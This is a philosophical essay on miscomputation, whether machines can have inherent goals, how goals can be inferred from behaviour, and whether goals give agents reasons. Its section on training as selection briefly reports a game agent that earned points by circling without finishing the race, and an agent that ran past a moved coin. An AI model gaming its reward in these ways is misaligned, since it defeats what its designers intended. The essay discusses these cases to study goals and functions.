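Tucker holds that a system's own structure determines what it computes, while the norms for what it should compute come from outside it. The broken adder's parts and their causal connections make it an XOR circuit, wherever it is and whoever owns it. The norm could come from a designer's intentions or, in a living thing, from evolutionary history. The adder miscomputes because it computes XOR when it should add. Tucker doesn't choose between theories of where norms come from, because any of the standard ones allows such a mismatch.

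On this account, the two descriptions of the circuit are compatible. It computes XOR, but its purpose is addition, which the customer cares about because she wants sums.

Another approach uses the norms to help determine what a damaged machine is doing. Piccinini suggested to Tucker that a damaged machine's voltages count as the digits they would be in a sound machine of the same kind. Tucker's objection can be adapted to a single XOR gate. In a sound gate, anything up to 3 volts is a 0 and anything above 5 volts is a 1. Suppose a faulty gate responds to everything up to 6 volts in the same way, receives 6 volts on both inputs, and puts out 3. By the standards of the sound gate, it has turned 1 and 1 into 0, as an XOR gate should. But this gate responds to 6 volts exactly as it responds to 3, so Tucker would say that it has turned 0 and 0 into 0. The output voltage is acceptable, but the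 gate has still gone wrong because it groups the voltages incorrectly.

A drawback of Tucker's view is that it implies there is computation in unlikely places. Even a solar system may compute some function, since it needs no purpose to do so. Tucker considers this a minor problem, and adds that Piccinini would have to say the same about a solar system if a god or a very clever alien decided to use it for computing.

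### Dewhurst's denial

Dewhurst agrees that a machine's physical structure determines what it computes, and concludes that there is no such thing as miscomputation. His main example is an AND gate whose sensitivity has changed so that one high input is enough to make its output high, which means it now computes OR. Dewhurst accepts that the gate has malfunctioned but denies that it has miscomputed, because the only rule it follows is the one in its physical structure, and it follows the new rule as well as the old one.

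He treats the other cases similarly. He attributes each error either to a mistake by the designer, the factory, the programmer or the user, or to a hardware fault such as a broken carry line. He sees no further kind of error that could be called "miscomputation".

He is surely right that nothing goes wrong when the broken adder computes XOR. But his claim that such a system computes correctly relative to its actual structure seems too strong. If the standard changes with the circuit, the circuit can't make mistakes, so "correctly" adds nothing to "computes". It would be better to say that the circuit, considered only as a physical structure, computes neither correctly nor incorrectly. Coelho Mollo similarly says that a causal structure, as such, can't succeed or fail.

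Coelho Mollo thinks we should keep the notion of miscomputation because scientists use it in explanations, for example in computational psychiatry. Dewhurst answers that many of the psychiatric cases may involve a sound system in the wrong environment. He borrows an example from Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, about a child who becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home and later, in safer surroundings, is diagnosed with conduct disorder. The behaviour was adaptive where the child learned it. Similarly, the locksmith's circuit would give wrong totals in a cash register even though the circuit itself had not changed.

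Dewhurst's disagreement with Tucker may be mostly about words. Dewhurst allows that a mismatch between what a system does and what it should do explains what people usually call miscomputation, but he wants to reserve "computation" for what the system does.

### The dilemma

Dewhurst's conclusion is also a problem for accounts that make norms essential to computation. Fresco and Shagrir (2026), in *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, argue that such accounts face difficulties whether the norm is to compute one specific function or just some function.

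Suppose that the adder's norm is to add. When it gives 2 for 3 + 1, it doesn't comply with the norm, so it isn't computing and therefore isn't miscomputing either, like the adder with the dead battery. The case of 1 + 2, for which the broken adder correctly gives 3, is also odd. If we apply the norm to one sum at a time, the circuit computes for nine of its inputs and not for the other seven, although its gates work the same way for all of them. If we apply the norm to all sixteen inputs together, the circuit isn't computing even when it gives the right answer.

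Now suppose the norm is to compute some function or other. The broken adder computes XOR, so it complies and has made no error. Other damage wouldn't produce an error either, because the damaged circuit would either compute some function and comply, or compute nothing and so not miscompute.

A defender of norms might reply that a thing can have a function without fulfilling it. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, and Piccinini's definition requires only that a computing system have the function of computing. So the broken adder is still a computing system. But so is the adder with the dead battery, and we still need to explain why only one of them is computing.

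She might look at the parts instead. The gates in the broken adder all do what they should, and only the lines have failed. So perhaps the circuit computes because its gates comply with their norms, and miscomputes because the circuit as a whole doesn't comply with its own. This explanation works for the adder but not for Dewhurst's AND gate, which has no smaller gates inside it.

Tucker avoids the dilemma by denying that computing consists in complying with a norm. For those who don't want to count solar systems as computing, he also sketches a compromise called quasi-individualism. On this view, a system computes only if it has the function of computing, but its internal structure alone determines what it computes. This lets us use both norms from the dilemma. The general norm, to compute something, helps to qualify the broken adder as a computer. Its structure makes it compute XOR, which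 is an error under the specific norm, to add.

Engineers who set out to build an adder want something that computes, since anything that adds computes, though they don't want it to compute just any function. If you order lasagne and the waiter brings soup, he has brought you food, but not what you ordered. The soup is food whatever you ordered, and the compromise works only if a circuit's activity is likewise a computation whatever the circuit was meant to compute. If the circuit's structure makes its activity an XOR computation, that activity can be a computation and still be the wrong one. But the dilemma remains if the circuit computes only when it does what it should.

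### Whose standard?

So the broken adder can be in error, provided it ought to be adding. Whether it ought to doesn't depend only on its structure and outputs, since the locksmith's circuit has the same structure and outputs as the customer's. Both circuits may even have started as working adders, so their original behavior can't explain why one would be in error and the other not. Piccinini explains this by their purposes, and Tucker by norms from outside the circuits. Dewhurst considers only what the circuits do, and he finds no computational error in either.

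Suppose that the customer sells her broken adder to the locksmith. If the user's purposes set the standard, the output 010 changes from wrong to right with the sale, though nobody has touched the circuit. If the original designer's intentions set the standard, the device still makes errors, even though it works perfectly as the locksmith's lock. Tucker allows that conflicting norms might apply to one device, which could then miscompute relative to one norm but not the other. Similarly, Dewhurst says that a computer infected with a virus malfunctions relative to the host system but works very well relative to the virus or its designer.

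The physical structure does limit which standards can apply. As Tucker explains, Piccinini holds that people can give a thing the function of computing something only if it, or a properly working thing of its kind, can compute it. Nobody can give a colourful rock the function of running the video game Minecraft, although they could make it a paperweight.

The purpose doesn't have to be a person's. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) imagine a plankton with two light sensors that can each register no light, dim light or bright light. The plankton drifts if both register no light, swims upward if both register bright light, and moves sideways in every other case.

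This behaviour fits two logical functions. If we group dim light with no light, and sideways movement with drifting, the plankton computes AND, because it swims up only when both sensors register bright light. If we group dim light with bright light, and sideways movement with swimming up, it computes OR, because any light at all makes it move. Fresco and colleagues argue that the plankton's way of life can settle which function it computes. It computes AND if the system evolved to take it up to the surface for food, and OR if the system evolved to get it away from crowds of competitors. On their account, a system's surroundings can help determine what it computes as well as what it should compute.

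They accept that this makes computation depend on context. Suppose some of the plankton move to another continent and thrive there, but their bodies no longer use the light system's output. Fresco and colleagues say the light system no longer computes, even though its structure is the same. This dependence on context makes it harder for them to say what is being computed when something goes wrong. Fresco and colleagues call it a miscomputation if the plankton swims up when neither sensor registers light, but that movement fits neither AND nor OR. They could follow Tucker and let the faulty system's structure determine what it is computing at that moment. Its evolutionary history would still make the movement an error, even though nobody designed the plankton or has any use for it.

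## Can a processor have a goal of its own?

The adder got its purpose from a customer or a locksmith, but nobody gave the plankton's light system its purpose. Perhaps a machine could have an inherent goal too. Philosophers and engineers have looked for the source of goals in feedback, in somebody's intentions, in a history of selection, and in how living things maintain themselves.

### Feedback

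Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow worked on a device during the Second World War to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the difference between the present state and a goal.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Norbert Wiener, Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth argue that some machines are purposeful in themselves. Their example is a torpedo that seeks its target. As it travels, signals from the target correct deviations in its course, a process called negative feedback. They don't count a clock as purposeful, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition, or a gun, because someone can just as well fire it at random.

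Feedback adds a loop to computation. The adder's output has no effect on its next input, but when the torpedo turns, the signals it receives change. Feedback also introduces a kind of error, the distance still separating the torpedo from its target. If the torpedo overcorrects, it will swing further and further from side to side until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that patients with a diseased cerebellum similarly swing a glass of water more and more widely as they bring it to their mouths.

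However, a torpedo launched a kilometre from its target starts with an "error" of a kilometre, even though it is working perfectly. Suppose a technician then swaps two wires, so that the torpedo turns away from every ship it detects. Its behaviour gives us no reason to call it a failed attacker instead of a successful avoider.

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admitted that this was vague. But they held that the purpose of a person's voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. Even if that is true of people, it doesn't settle which purpose the rewired torpedo has. The philosopher Hans Jonas, an early critic of cybernetics, objected that its founders had confused having a purpose with serving one. The crew that fires the torpedo wants to sink the ship, and the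 torpedo serves that purpose.

### Borrowed goals

Intentions provide the standard of success or failure that feedback lacks. The rewired torpedo has failed because the navy wanted it to hit ships, but that makes the goal the navy's rather than the torpedo's own.

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John consider a hammer that its owner uses only as a doorstop. Steve thinks there is no deep fact about whether it is still for pounding nails, since that depends on people's intentions. Ramana thinks the function lies in the hammer itself, in whatever about its arrangement of matter makes it suitable for nails. But Ramana also says the hammer was always a doorstop. If a thing has every function it would be good at, it has a great many functions and could not fail at any of them.

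Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that AI systems have no goals of their own. Aristotle observed that a wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Being a bed gives it no tendencies of its own, and its purpose comes from the people who make and use it. On Fourie's view, an AI system may have complex internal dynamics, but its goals still come from the people who design, train and deploy it.

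Being designed by someone else doesn't seem to settle whether a system has goals of its own, though. If chemists one day assemble a living bacterium from bottled ingredients, they will have designed it, but once it is feeding and dividing, it would be odd to say that all its goals are the chemists' goals. Similarly, a child can have her own plans even if her parents had her to produce an heir.

### Reading a goal off behaviour

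If a system's origins don't settle what its goals are, we might try to infer them from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning methods take a record of behaviour and infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The usual assumption is that the agent chooses the actions with the highest rewards, perhaps with some random mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer about an agent's preferences without assuming that the agent is rational. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and irrationality. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

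Imagine a mouse at a fork, with cheese on the left and nothing on the right. The mouse always goes left. At least three accounts of it are possible:

| Account of the mouse | Reward for left | Reward for right | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the cheese and gets it | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| It wants to avoid the cheese and always blunders | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
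| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the rewards are |

A maximiser with rewards of 1 and 0 makes the same choice as a minimiser with rewards of −1 and 0. Adding more forks doesn't help, because we can fill in the table for each new fork in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since we can always choose a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the behaviour. So even complete knowledge of what an agent would do in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function.

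Preferring the simplest account that fits gives us little reason to reject the second account, even if it seems perverse, because neither account can be much simpler than the other. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the first account into the second takes only a few extra instructions, which put a minus sign in front of the rewards and have the planner reverse the sign again before it chooses. The same change turns the second account into the first.

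This works for any account, including a subtle and accurate one of a human being. If we reverse that account, so that she wants the opposite of everything we think she wants and consistently acts against her own wishes, the result is about as simple as the original.

Simplicity may even count against the accurate account of a person. Any account of her determines what she does, so a program that produces the account needs only a little more code to produce her behaviour. A little more code then turns her behaviour into an account that assigns a reward of 1 to each thing she does and 0 to everything else. This account, on which she never makes a mistake, must therefore be nearly as simple as the simplest one.

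An accurate account would have to say where she goes wrong. For example, when people have just looked at the last digits of their social security numbers, those digits affect how much they will pay for goods. The account would have to separate this bias from what they really want, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her behaviour alone doesn't contain this information, so the accurate account will be longer, though they don't claim to have proved this last step. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the accurate account was a single symbol.

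They conclude that we can't infer what people want without "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. We must share such assumptions, since we agree fairly often about each other's wishes and mistakes.

The theorem is a problem for goals that set a standard, which are the ones we are looking for. We could avoid it by defining a system's goal as whatever the system tends to bring about. The mouse's goal would then be to get the cheese, but the rewired torpedo's goal would be to avoid ships, and no system could regularly fail at its goal.

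### Later attempts

Later work has mostly confirmed that the assumptions do much of the work. Even if we assume that an agent chooses perfectly, many reward functions fit its choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for a whole family of them:

```
new reward = old reward + β × (expected h of the next state) − h(current state)
```

Here h assigns any number we like to each state, and β is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. The agent gets a bonus for arriving in a state and gives it back on leaving. Over a long journey the bonuses cancel, except for the starting state's, so the best route stays the same. We can't tell from the route whether the mouse values each step towards the cheese or only the eating.

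*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning what to do. If we assume only that its choices become nearly as good as the best ones over time, its behaviour reveals only which action it prefers in each state, not how it ranks the others. We can infer much more if we assume that it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but that assumption requires the agent to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

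Another approach is to measure how far a system pursues a given goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this by calculating how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming the goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because avoiding a goal counts the same as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give a negative score to any mouse that does worse than chance. That is sensible, but it assumes that creatures usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which a committed sceptic about the mouse denies.

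Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a problem that remains even if we grant that assumption. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. Further tests could separate some of these goals, but we can always describe the goal more finely. They conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, only of how well a model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) adds that a reward function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with any system that produces outputs.

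In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square on a grid. In one version, the grid also contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the key had become a minor goal or was just a distraction, so it might help to look inside the model.

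Arghal and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. This is progress, because a wrong move that fits a wrong map is evidence that the model was mistaken about the location, not that it had some other goal. But the researchers had given the model its goal in their instructions.

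Finding rewards inside a machine would not fully settle whether it has a goal of its own, either. Suppose we open up a robot mouse and find a 1 stored for "left", a 0 stored for "right", and a circuit that picks the larger number. We could call the numbers rewards, or we could call them penalties and say the circuit picks the option with the largest penalty. We had the same choice with the logic gate, where high voltage could be 1 or 0.

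Knowing the goal wouldn't always be enough to predict behaviour, either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the results of each. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the observations so far. On one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. On the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. So we may not know which treatment the system will choose, even if we know its goal exactly.

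### A history of selection

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a hose leaking gas in a laboratory. The gas knocks out the scientist who would otherwise have mended the hose, so the leak continues because of its effect. Yet nobody would say that the leak is *for* knocking out scientists.

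Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this case by basing a thing's function on what its ancestors did. A heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, and so helped animals to leave descendants with hearts. The leak has no such ancestry, so the theory gives it no function. A heart that never beats still has the function of pumping, which it fails to perform, because it descends from hearts that pumped.

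Selection therefore gives a computing system a history, which allows for errors that its present structure alone can't account for. That history also allows for mistakes without malfunction, as Toribio (2008) argues in *Normativity*. Her example, taken from John Haugeland, is a bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. One day it makes a mistake by refusing a harmless yellow one, even though its eyes and brain are working properly.

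Toribio doubts that selection can explain a more demanding kind of mistake. Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learnt that Paris is larger than St. Louis. He then asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons and tell him he should have done better, but it would be silly to say this to the bird.

Other objections concern the theory's reliance on history. Ramana and his friends discuss a creature, identical to Ramana molecule for molecule, that forms by a freak accident in a swamp. Its heart pumps blood just as well as his, but it has no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory it isn't for pumping and wouldn't be malfunctioning if it stopped. Some philosophers accept this. Ramana and his colleagues find it hard to believe, and Ramana suspects that evolution explains only how things with functions came to exist, not what it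 is to have a function.

### Training as selection

An artificial neural network also has a history. It computes with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program scores the network's performance, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. After many rounds, the weights have their current values because similar values improved the score.

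This fits Wright's account well but Millikan's less well, because ordinary training adjusts a single network instead of breeding from the best of many, and it calculates how slightly different networks would behave without building them. But some theories of selected function don't require breeding. Justin Garson allows a connection in the brain to acquire a function by outlasting competing connections, and Fred Dretske thought that an internal state could acquire one when an animal learns to use it. It would be hard to accept these cases and rule out every trained network.

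If training does confer functions, they needn't match what the designers wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and learned to get a high score by crashing round in circles without ever finishing the course. The program failed to do what its designers intended, but training had selected it for its score, so on a selection theory it was performing its function. It can have that function even though people chose the scoring rule, just as a greyhound's legs are for running even though breeders chose which greyhounds to mate.

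It can be hard to say exactly what training has selected for. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Perhaps the agent's function was to get the coin, and it used the end of the level as a sign of the coin, as the bird uses yellow as a sign of poison. Or perhaps its function was to reach the end. The first answer seems better, because touching the coin triggered the reward, but getting the coin and reaching the end had always happened together in training.

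Training can plausibly give a network a teleological function, and with it a standard of correctness. But that standard doesn't come from the network's computation. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights, that network would compute the same outputs, but on a selection theory it would have no such function.

Dretske also doubted that a natural function is a norm. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and we have hearts as a result. These are facts about the past. We think that a heart *ought* to pump because we want people to live. The malaria parasite has proteins whose function is to hide it from our immune systems, but when they fail, we don't think they ought to have worked.

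A defender can reply that selection still supplies a standard in the generic sense, for the parasite as much as for us. This seems right, but any rule supplies a standard of that kind, so supplying one is a modest achievement. Selection adds a principled way to pick out one rule as the thing's function.

### Keeping oneself going

Jonas thought that organisms have purposes of their own because they have to keep going to exist. A torpedo can sit in storage for ten years and remain a torpedo, but an animal dies if it stops taking in new matter and energy for long. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. In a cell, for example, enzymes help build the membrane that holds them together.

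Mark Bickhard developed a theory of norms from similar ideas. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air. A bacterium also changes what it does as conditions change. It keeps swimming if the sugar around it is increasing, and tumbles in a new direction if it isn't. Saccharin can fool some bacteria into swimming towards it, although it doesn't feed them. The bacterium is working normally, but it is wasting energy it needs to stay alive.

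This account has advantages over the others. It doesn't require a history, because the creature from the swamp has needs from its first minute. And a bacterium that swam away from sugar would starve, whereas the rewired torpedo works well as a ship-avoider. But we have to assume that staying alive is success before starvation can count against the idea that a well-fed bacterium wants to starve and keeps blundering into food. This is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, and self-maintenance makes it look natural without proving it.

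It is also hard to say how much self-maintenance is enough. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, require an organisation that regenerates the parts and constraints it depends on, as a cell does when it makes its own enzymes. Stability isn't sufficient, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can also be stable, yet a flame doesn't make its own wick and a thermostat doesn't make its own parts. For agency, the system must also anticipate what will happen and adjust its dealings with its surroundings accordingly. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that an ordinary artefact's purpose comes from outside and an organism's from within, but they don't claim that this contrast alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

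### Does it have to be alive?

In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which is mainly about consciousness, Bishop and Nasuto also argue that computation can't give a system's states any significance for the system itself. Their reason is that an observer has to decide where the system begins and ends, which physical differences count as different states, and what those states stand for. They think metabolism doesn't depend on an observer in this way, and that significance requires something like metabolism.

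The premise is partly right, since nothing in a logic gate makes high voltage a 1. But relabeling the gate doesn't change its causes and effects, and those are what guide a robot around a room. A robot's circuits might therefore matter to it in some way even if we invented the 0s and 1s. The premise implies only that computing something wouldn't be the reason they mattered.

Biologists also have to decide where an organism ends, for example whether the bacteria in your gut are part of you. If such decisions made computation depend on an observer, they would make metabolism depend on one too. Bishop and Nasuto could answer that a cell draws its own boundary by building a membrane. That is a good answer, but it relies on self-production and would apply equally to a machine that built and repaired its own casing.

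Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, takes the opposing view that staying alive has a computational structure, which could exist in silicon as well as in cells. Page's working hypothesis is that any adaptive system must perform six operations, including evaluating things as good or bad for its persistence and distinguishing itself from its surroundings. Even if this is correct, it shows only that the operations are necessary. Page's claim about machines is also limited to those that must adapt in order to persist.

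That condition isn't part of the program. Suppose a robot finds its own fuel, replaces its worn parts and falls apart if it stops, and we copy its program onto a laptop and run it in a simulated world. The laptop performs the same computation, but it doesn't feed or repair anything, and it is unharmed if the simulated robot "starves". If the real robot has a goal of its own, that is because its computation helps to keep it going. So a processor could perhaps have a goal of its own, but we couldn't tell whether it did from a description of its processing.

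### The man who gives his life

Self-maintenance may also set the wrong standard. Suppose a man runs into a burning house to save his daughter, knowing that he will probably die. If the standard for what he does is his own survival, he is making a mistake like the bacterium's, only worse. But he knows what he is doing, and he may have a very good reason.

Honeybees raise a simpler version of the problem, since a bee that stings a mammal usually dies. In the bee's case, we can say that the colony is what maintains itself. It is less attractive to say that the father is right because his family or species will survive, since he might give his life for a stranger.

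Defenders of the account usually reply that things other than bodies can maintain themselves. Bickhard holds that persons are partly social beings, with norms that go beyond those of their bodies. Other philosophers in this tradition say that habits and ways of life can also sustain themselves and have standards of their own. López-Díaz and Gershenson allow that some systems can remake the norms that define their future viability. On this view, the father is acting as the person he has become, and saving himself would betray that person.

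This explains how he can have a goal other than survival. But the person he has become will die in the fire along with his body, so survival, even in this wider sense, can't be what makes his action right. The reply would also apply to a gangster who dies to protect his boss's drug money, if loyalty to the gang has become who he is.

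## Does serving a goal give a system reasons?

The gangster's loyalty is his own, but it is hard to believe that it gives him a reason to die for drug money. The same doubt arises about machines. Let us grant that a processor has an inherent goal, perhaps because its processing helps to keep it going. Someone might then argue as follows:

1. The processor has an inherent goal.
2. Processing correctly serves that goal.
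3. Therefore, the processor has a reason to process correctly.

The premises describe what the processor aims at and what would achieve it, but the conclusion is that something counts in favour of processing correctly. The argument therefore needs another premise, that any system with an inherent goal has a reason to do whatever serves that goal.

### Chess, teaspoons and stolen food

Chess shows why this premise isn't a truism. The player in the burning tournament hall had a winning move, but she really ought to have left the building. Paakkunainen's *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* gives a case in which you have made a bet and will probably lose your home unless you lose the game. The best chess move is still the one that leads to checkmate, but you have a strong reason not to make it.

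A chess program can have the inherent goal of winning with nothing of its own at stake. When it finds a checkmate in two moves, saying that it has a reason to move its queen may mean only that the move is the way to win, which nobody disputes. We can test whether the goal gives it a reason in any further sense by changing the goal.

Suppose a robot that fuels and repairs itself has the inherent goal of keeping an even number of teaspoons in a drawer. If someone takes a spoon, the premise implies that the robot has a reason to remove another. We can explain why the robot does this and say that it would otherwise have failed, but it is much harder to find anything that counts in favor of removing the spoon.

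Vile goals are a bigger problem for the view that serving a goal gives a system reasons. Paakkunainen imagines making up a game of stealing food from children, with standards for playing it well, and then being unable to stop. These facts don't seem to give the player any reason to take the food. A robot whose inherent goal is to steal the food doesn't seem to have a reason to take it either.

A defender of the premise could say that the robot does have a reason to steal, but that stronger reasons outweigh it. Reasons do sometimes lose, so this isn't absurd. But suppose the robot has no other goals. If all its reasons come from its goals, nothing outweighs its reason to steal, and it ought to go ahead. If the children's hunger outweighs that reason even though the robot doesn't care about it, then some reasons don't come from goals, and we would like to know why goals provide any. (Some philosophers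 think that all reasons depend on an agent's ends, and they may accept that the robot ought to steal.)

### The instrumental principle

The premise sounds plausible partly because it resembles a familiar principle about means and ends. People who want to catch the last train ought to leave in time for it, and there seems to be something wrong with someone who intends to catch it, knows when it leaves and stays on the sofa. Philosophers distinguish two forms of the principle by how much the word "ought" covers:

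```
Narrow:  if you have the end, then you ought to take the means
Wide:    you ought to make this true: if you have the end, you take the means
```

Ana intends to poison her neighbour's dog, and to do that she has to buy poison. The narrow principle implies that she ought to buy it, which can't be right. The wide principle implies only that she ought not to intend to poison the dog while refusing to buy the poison. She can comply either by buying the poison or by giving up the plan.

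The wide principle therefore gives her no reason to pursue her end. Similarly, a law against keeping a dog without a licence gives nobody a reason to keep a dog, since an owner can comply by getting a licence or by finding the dog another home. The wide principle can only extend a reason someone already has for an end to the means of achieving it. If Ana ought to cure the dog because it is ill, then she ought to buy the medicine.

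If we weaken "ought" to "has some reason to", the narrow principle becomes the premise that the processor argument needs, and the food-stealing robot is a problem for both the principle and the premise. The wide principle avoids the problem, but it implies only that the robot shouldn't have its goal and refuse the means. The robot would comply equally well if it had no goal.

This assumes that the robot can give up its goal. If it can't, it can comply with the wide principle only by stealing, just as an owner who can't part with her dog has to buy a licence. Even so, this needn't give the robot a reason to steal. Suppose Ana has a compulsion and can't stop intending to poison the dog. She can now avoid inconsistency only by buying the poison, but surely she should stay inconsistent and not buy it. So even if inconsistency is a fault, it doesn't follow that she or the robot has a reason to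 remove it by any means available.

### Aims that come with acting

Most agents act without the goal of counting teaspoons. Constitutivists believe that there is some other aim or principle that nobody could act without, and that agents have reasons because of it. Their view is the best hope for someone who thinks that an inherent aim can carry authority.

*The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) explains the appeal of grounding norms in action itself. We can ask what reason we have to follow any given norm, and it seems that we can answer only by appealing to another norm, which raises the same question. If one norm applied to us simply because we act, we could stop there.

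Christine Korsgaard distinguishes doing something from having something happen in you. If my strongest urge at the moment moves my arm, it is hard to say what makes the movement mine and not the urge's. To act, I have to bring my urges under a principle, and in doing so I make myself into a single agent, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. She argues that the principle has to be universal, and that this commits every agent to Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids acting on a principle that you couldn't will everyone to act on. On her view, as Leffler (2019) summarises it in *New Shmagency Worries*, people who didn't act on such principles would be mere heaps and not agents.

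If Korsgaard is right, stealing food from children isn't just another goal, because the thief violates a principle he is committed to whenever he acts. But the step from universal principles to morality is controversial. A sufficiently ruthless thief might be content for everyone to steal whatever they can.

David Velleman thinks that the aim of action is self-understanding. On his view, a drive to know what we are doing influences everything we do, including which desires we act on and how we fit them together. For example, someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets why she came usually stops until she remembers. Velleman also thinks that an action is better, as an action, the more sense it makes to the person doing it. His view requires less of agents than Korsgaard's does, but it also rules out less, since a gangster who dies for his boss may understand himself perfectly.

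Both views have to allow for acting badly. If only those who satisfy the categorical imperative act, then the thief doesn't act, much as the broken adder wouldn't compute if computing required adding correctly. On Paakkunainen's statement of Korsgaard's view, the thief can still act, because agents need only show the relevant dispositions to some degree, just as a player who overlooks a checkmate is still playing chess.

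### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argues that no view of this kind can explain where normativity comes from, even if it correctly describes what agency involves. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that agents must have. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that nobody acts without trying to constitute herself, it will reply that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead, and ask why it should act.

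If someone asks why they should follow the norm of agency, "because otherwise you won't be an agent" seems a poor answer, just as "because otherwise you won't be playing chess" is a poor answer to someone who doesn't care about chess. As Silverstein puts Enoch's point, constitutivists establish only that if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to do what the norm of agency requires. The reason to be an agent would have to come from somewhere else, so constitutivism couldn't fully explain reasons.

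Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency isn't like chess, for two reasons:

- Agency has the largest jurisdiction of any activity. Playing chess, giving up chess and taking up tennis are all exercises of agency.
- Agency is closed under reflection. You can leave the chessboard to think about whether to go on playing, but thinking about whether to go on being an agent is itself something that you do as an agent.

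You can't get outside agency by taking part in it half-heartedly, either. Someone forced at gunpoint to play chess might go through the motions without really playing, but if she tried to go through the motions of agency, her pretending would itself be a genuine action. Ferrero concludes that a shmagent cannot argue with us from outside agency. A creature indifferent to the standards of agency might say the right words, but only like a parrot that has learnt to recite a "shmagency mantra".

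Ferrero claims that an agent who asks whether to remain one has to ask the question as an agent. People can still stop being agents, since they can fall asleep or kill themselves, and Ferrero doesn't promise that an agent who asks the question will find a good reason to remain one.

Enoch has two rejoinders in a later paper, *Shmagency Revisited* (2011). He first objects, in a passage Leffler quotes, that inescapably doing something doesn't imply that you should do it, any more than simply doing it does. According to Leffler, Ferrero answers that inescapability only blocks the shmagent's question, and that constitutivists can explain the force of their norms in some other way. This is a fair answer, but it means that Ferrero's argument doesn't itself supply the authority we were looking for.

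Enoch also replies that it doesn't matter whether anyone can consistently ask the question. Paakkunainen describes his analogy of a philosopher who argues in a philosophy paper that nobody should write them. She is inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, the rest of us should still stop writing philosophy papers. Likewise, pointing out that the shmagent can't coherently complain about agency doesn't show that agency has authority.

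### Silverstein's reply

Silverstein defends constitutivism without relying on the claim that agency is inescapable. He thinks agency is easy to escape, since we do it every night when we fall asleep. We can't deliberately leave agency without acting, but he argues that this doesn't make it inescapable, just as having to do something in his office before he can leave doesn't make the office inescapable.

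Instead, he distinguishes two questions. One is whether to remain an agent, which is an ordinary practical question, like whether to take a nap or throw oneself on a grenade to save one's comrades. An agent can answer it using the norm of agency, and the norm keeps its authority even though the answer may be that she should stop being an agent, and so stop being subject to it. For instance, if pleasure were the aim of all action, an agent might get more pleasure by ceasing to pursue it.

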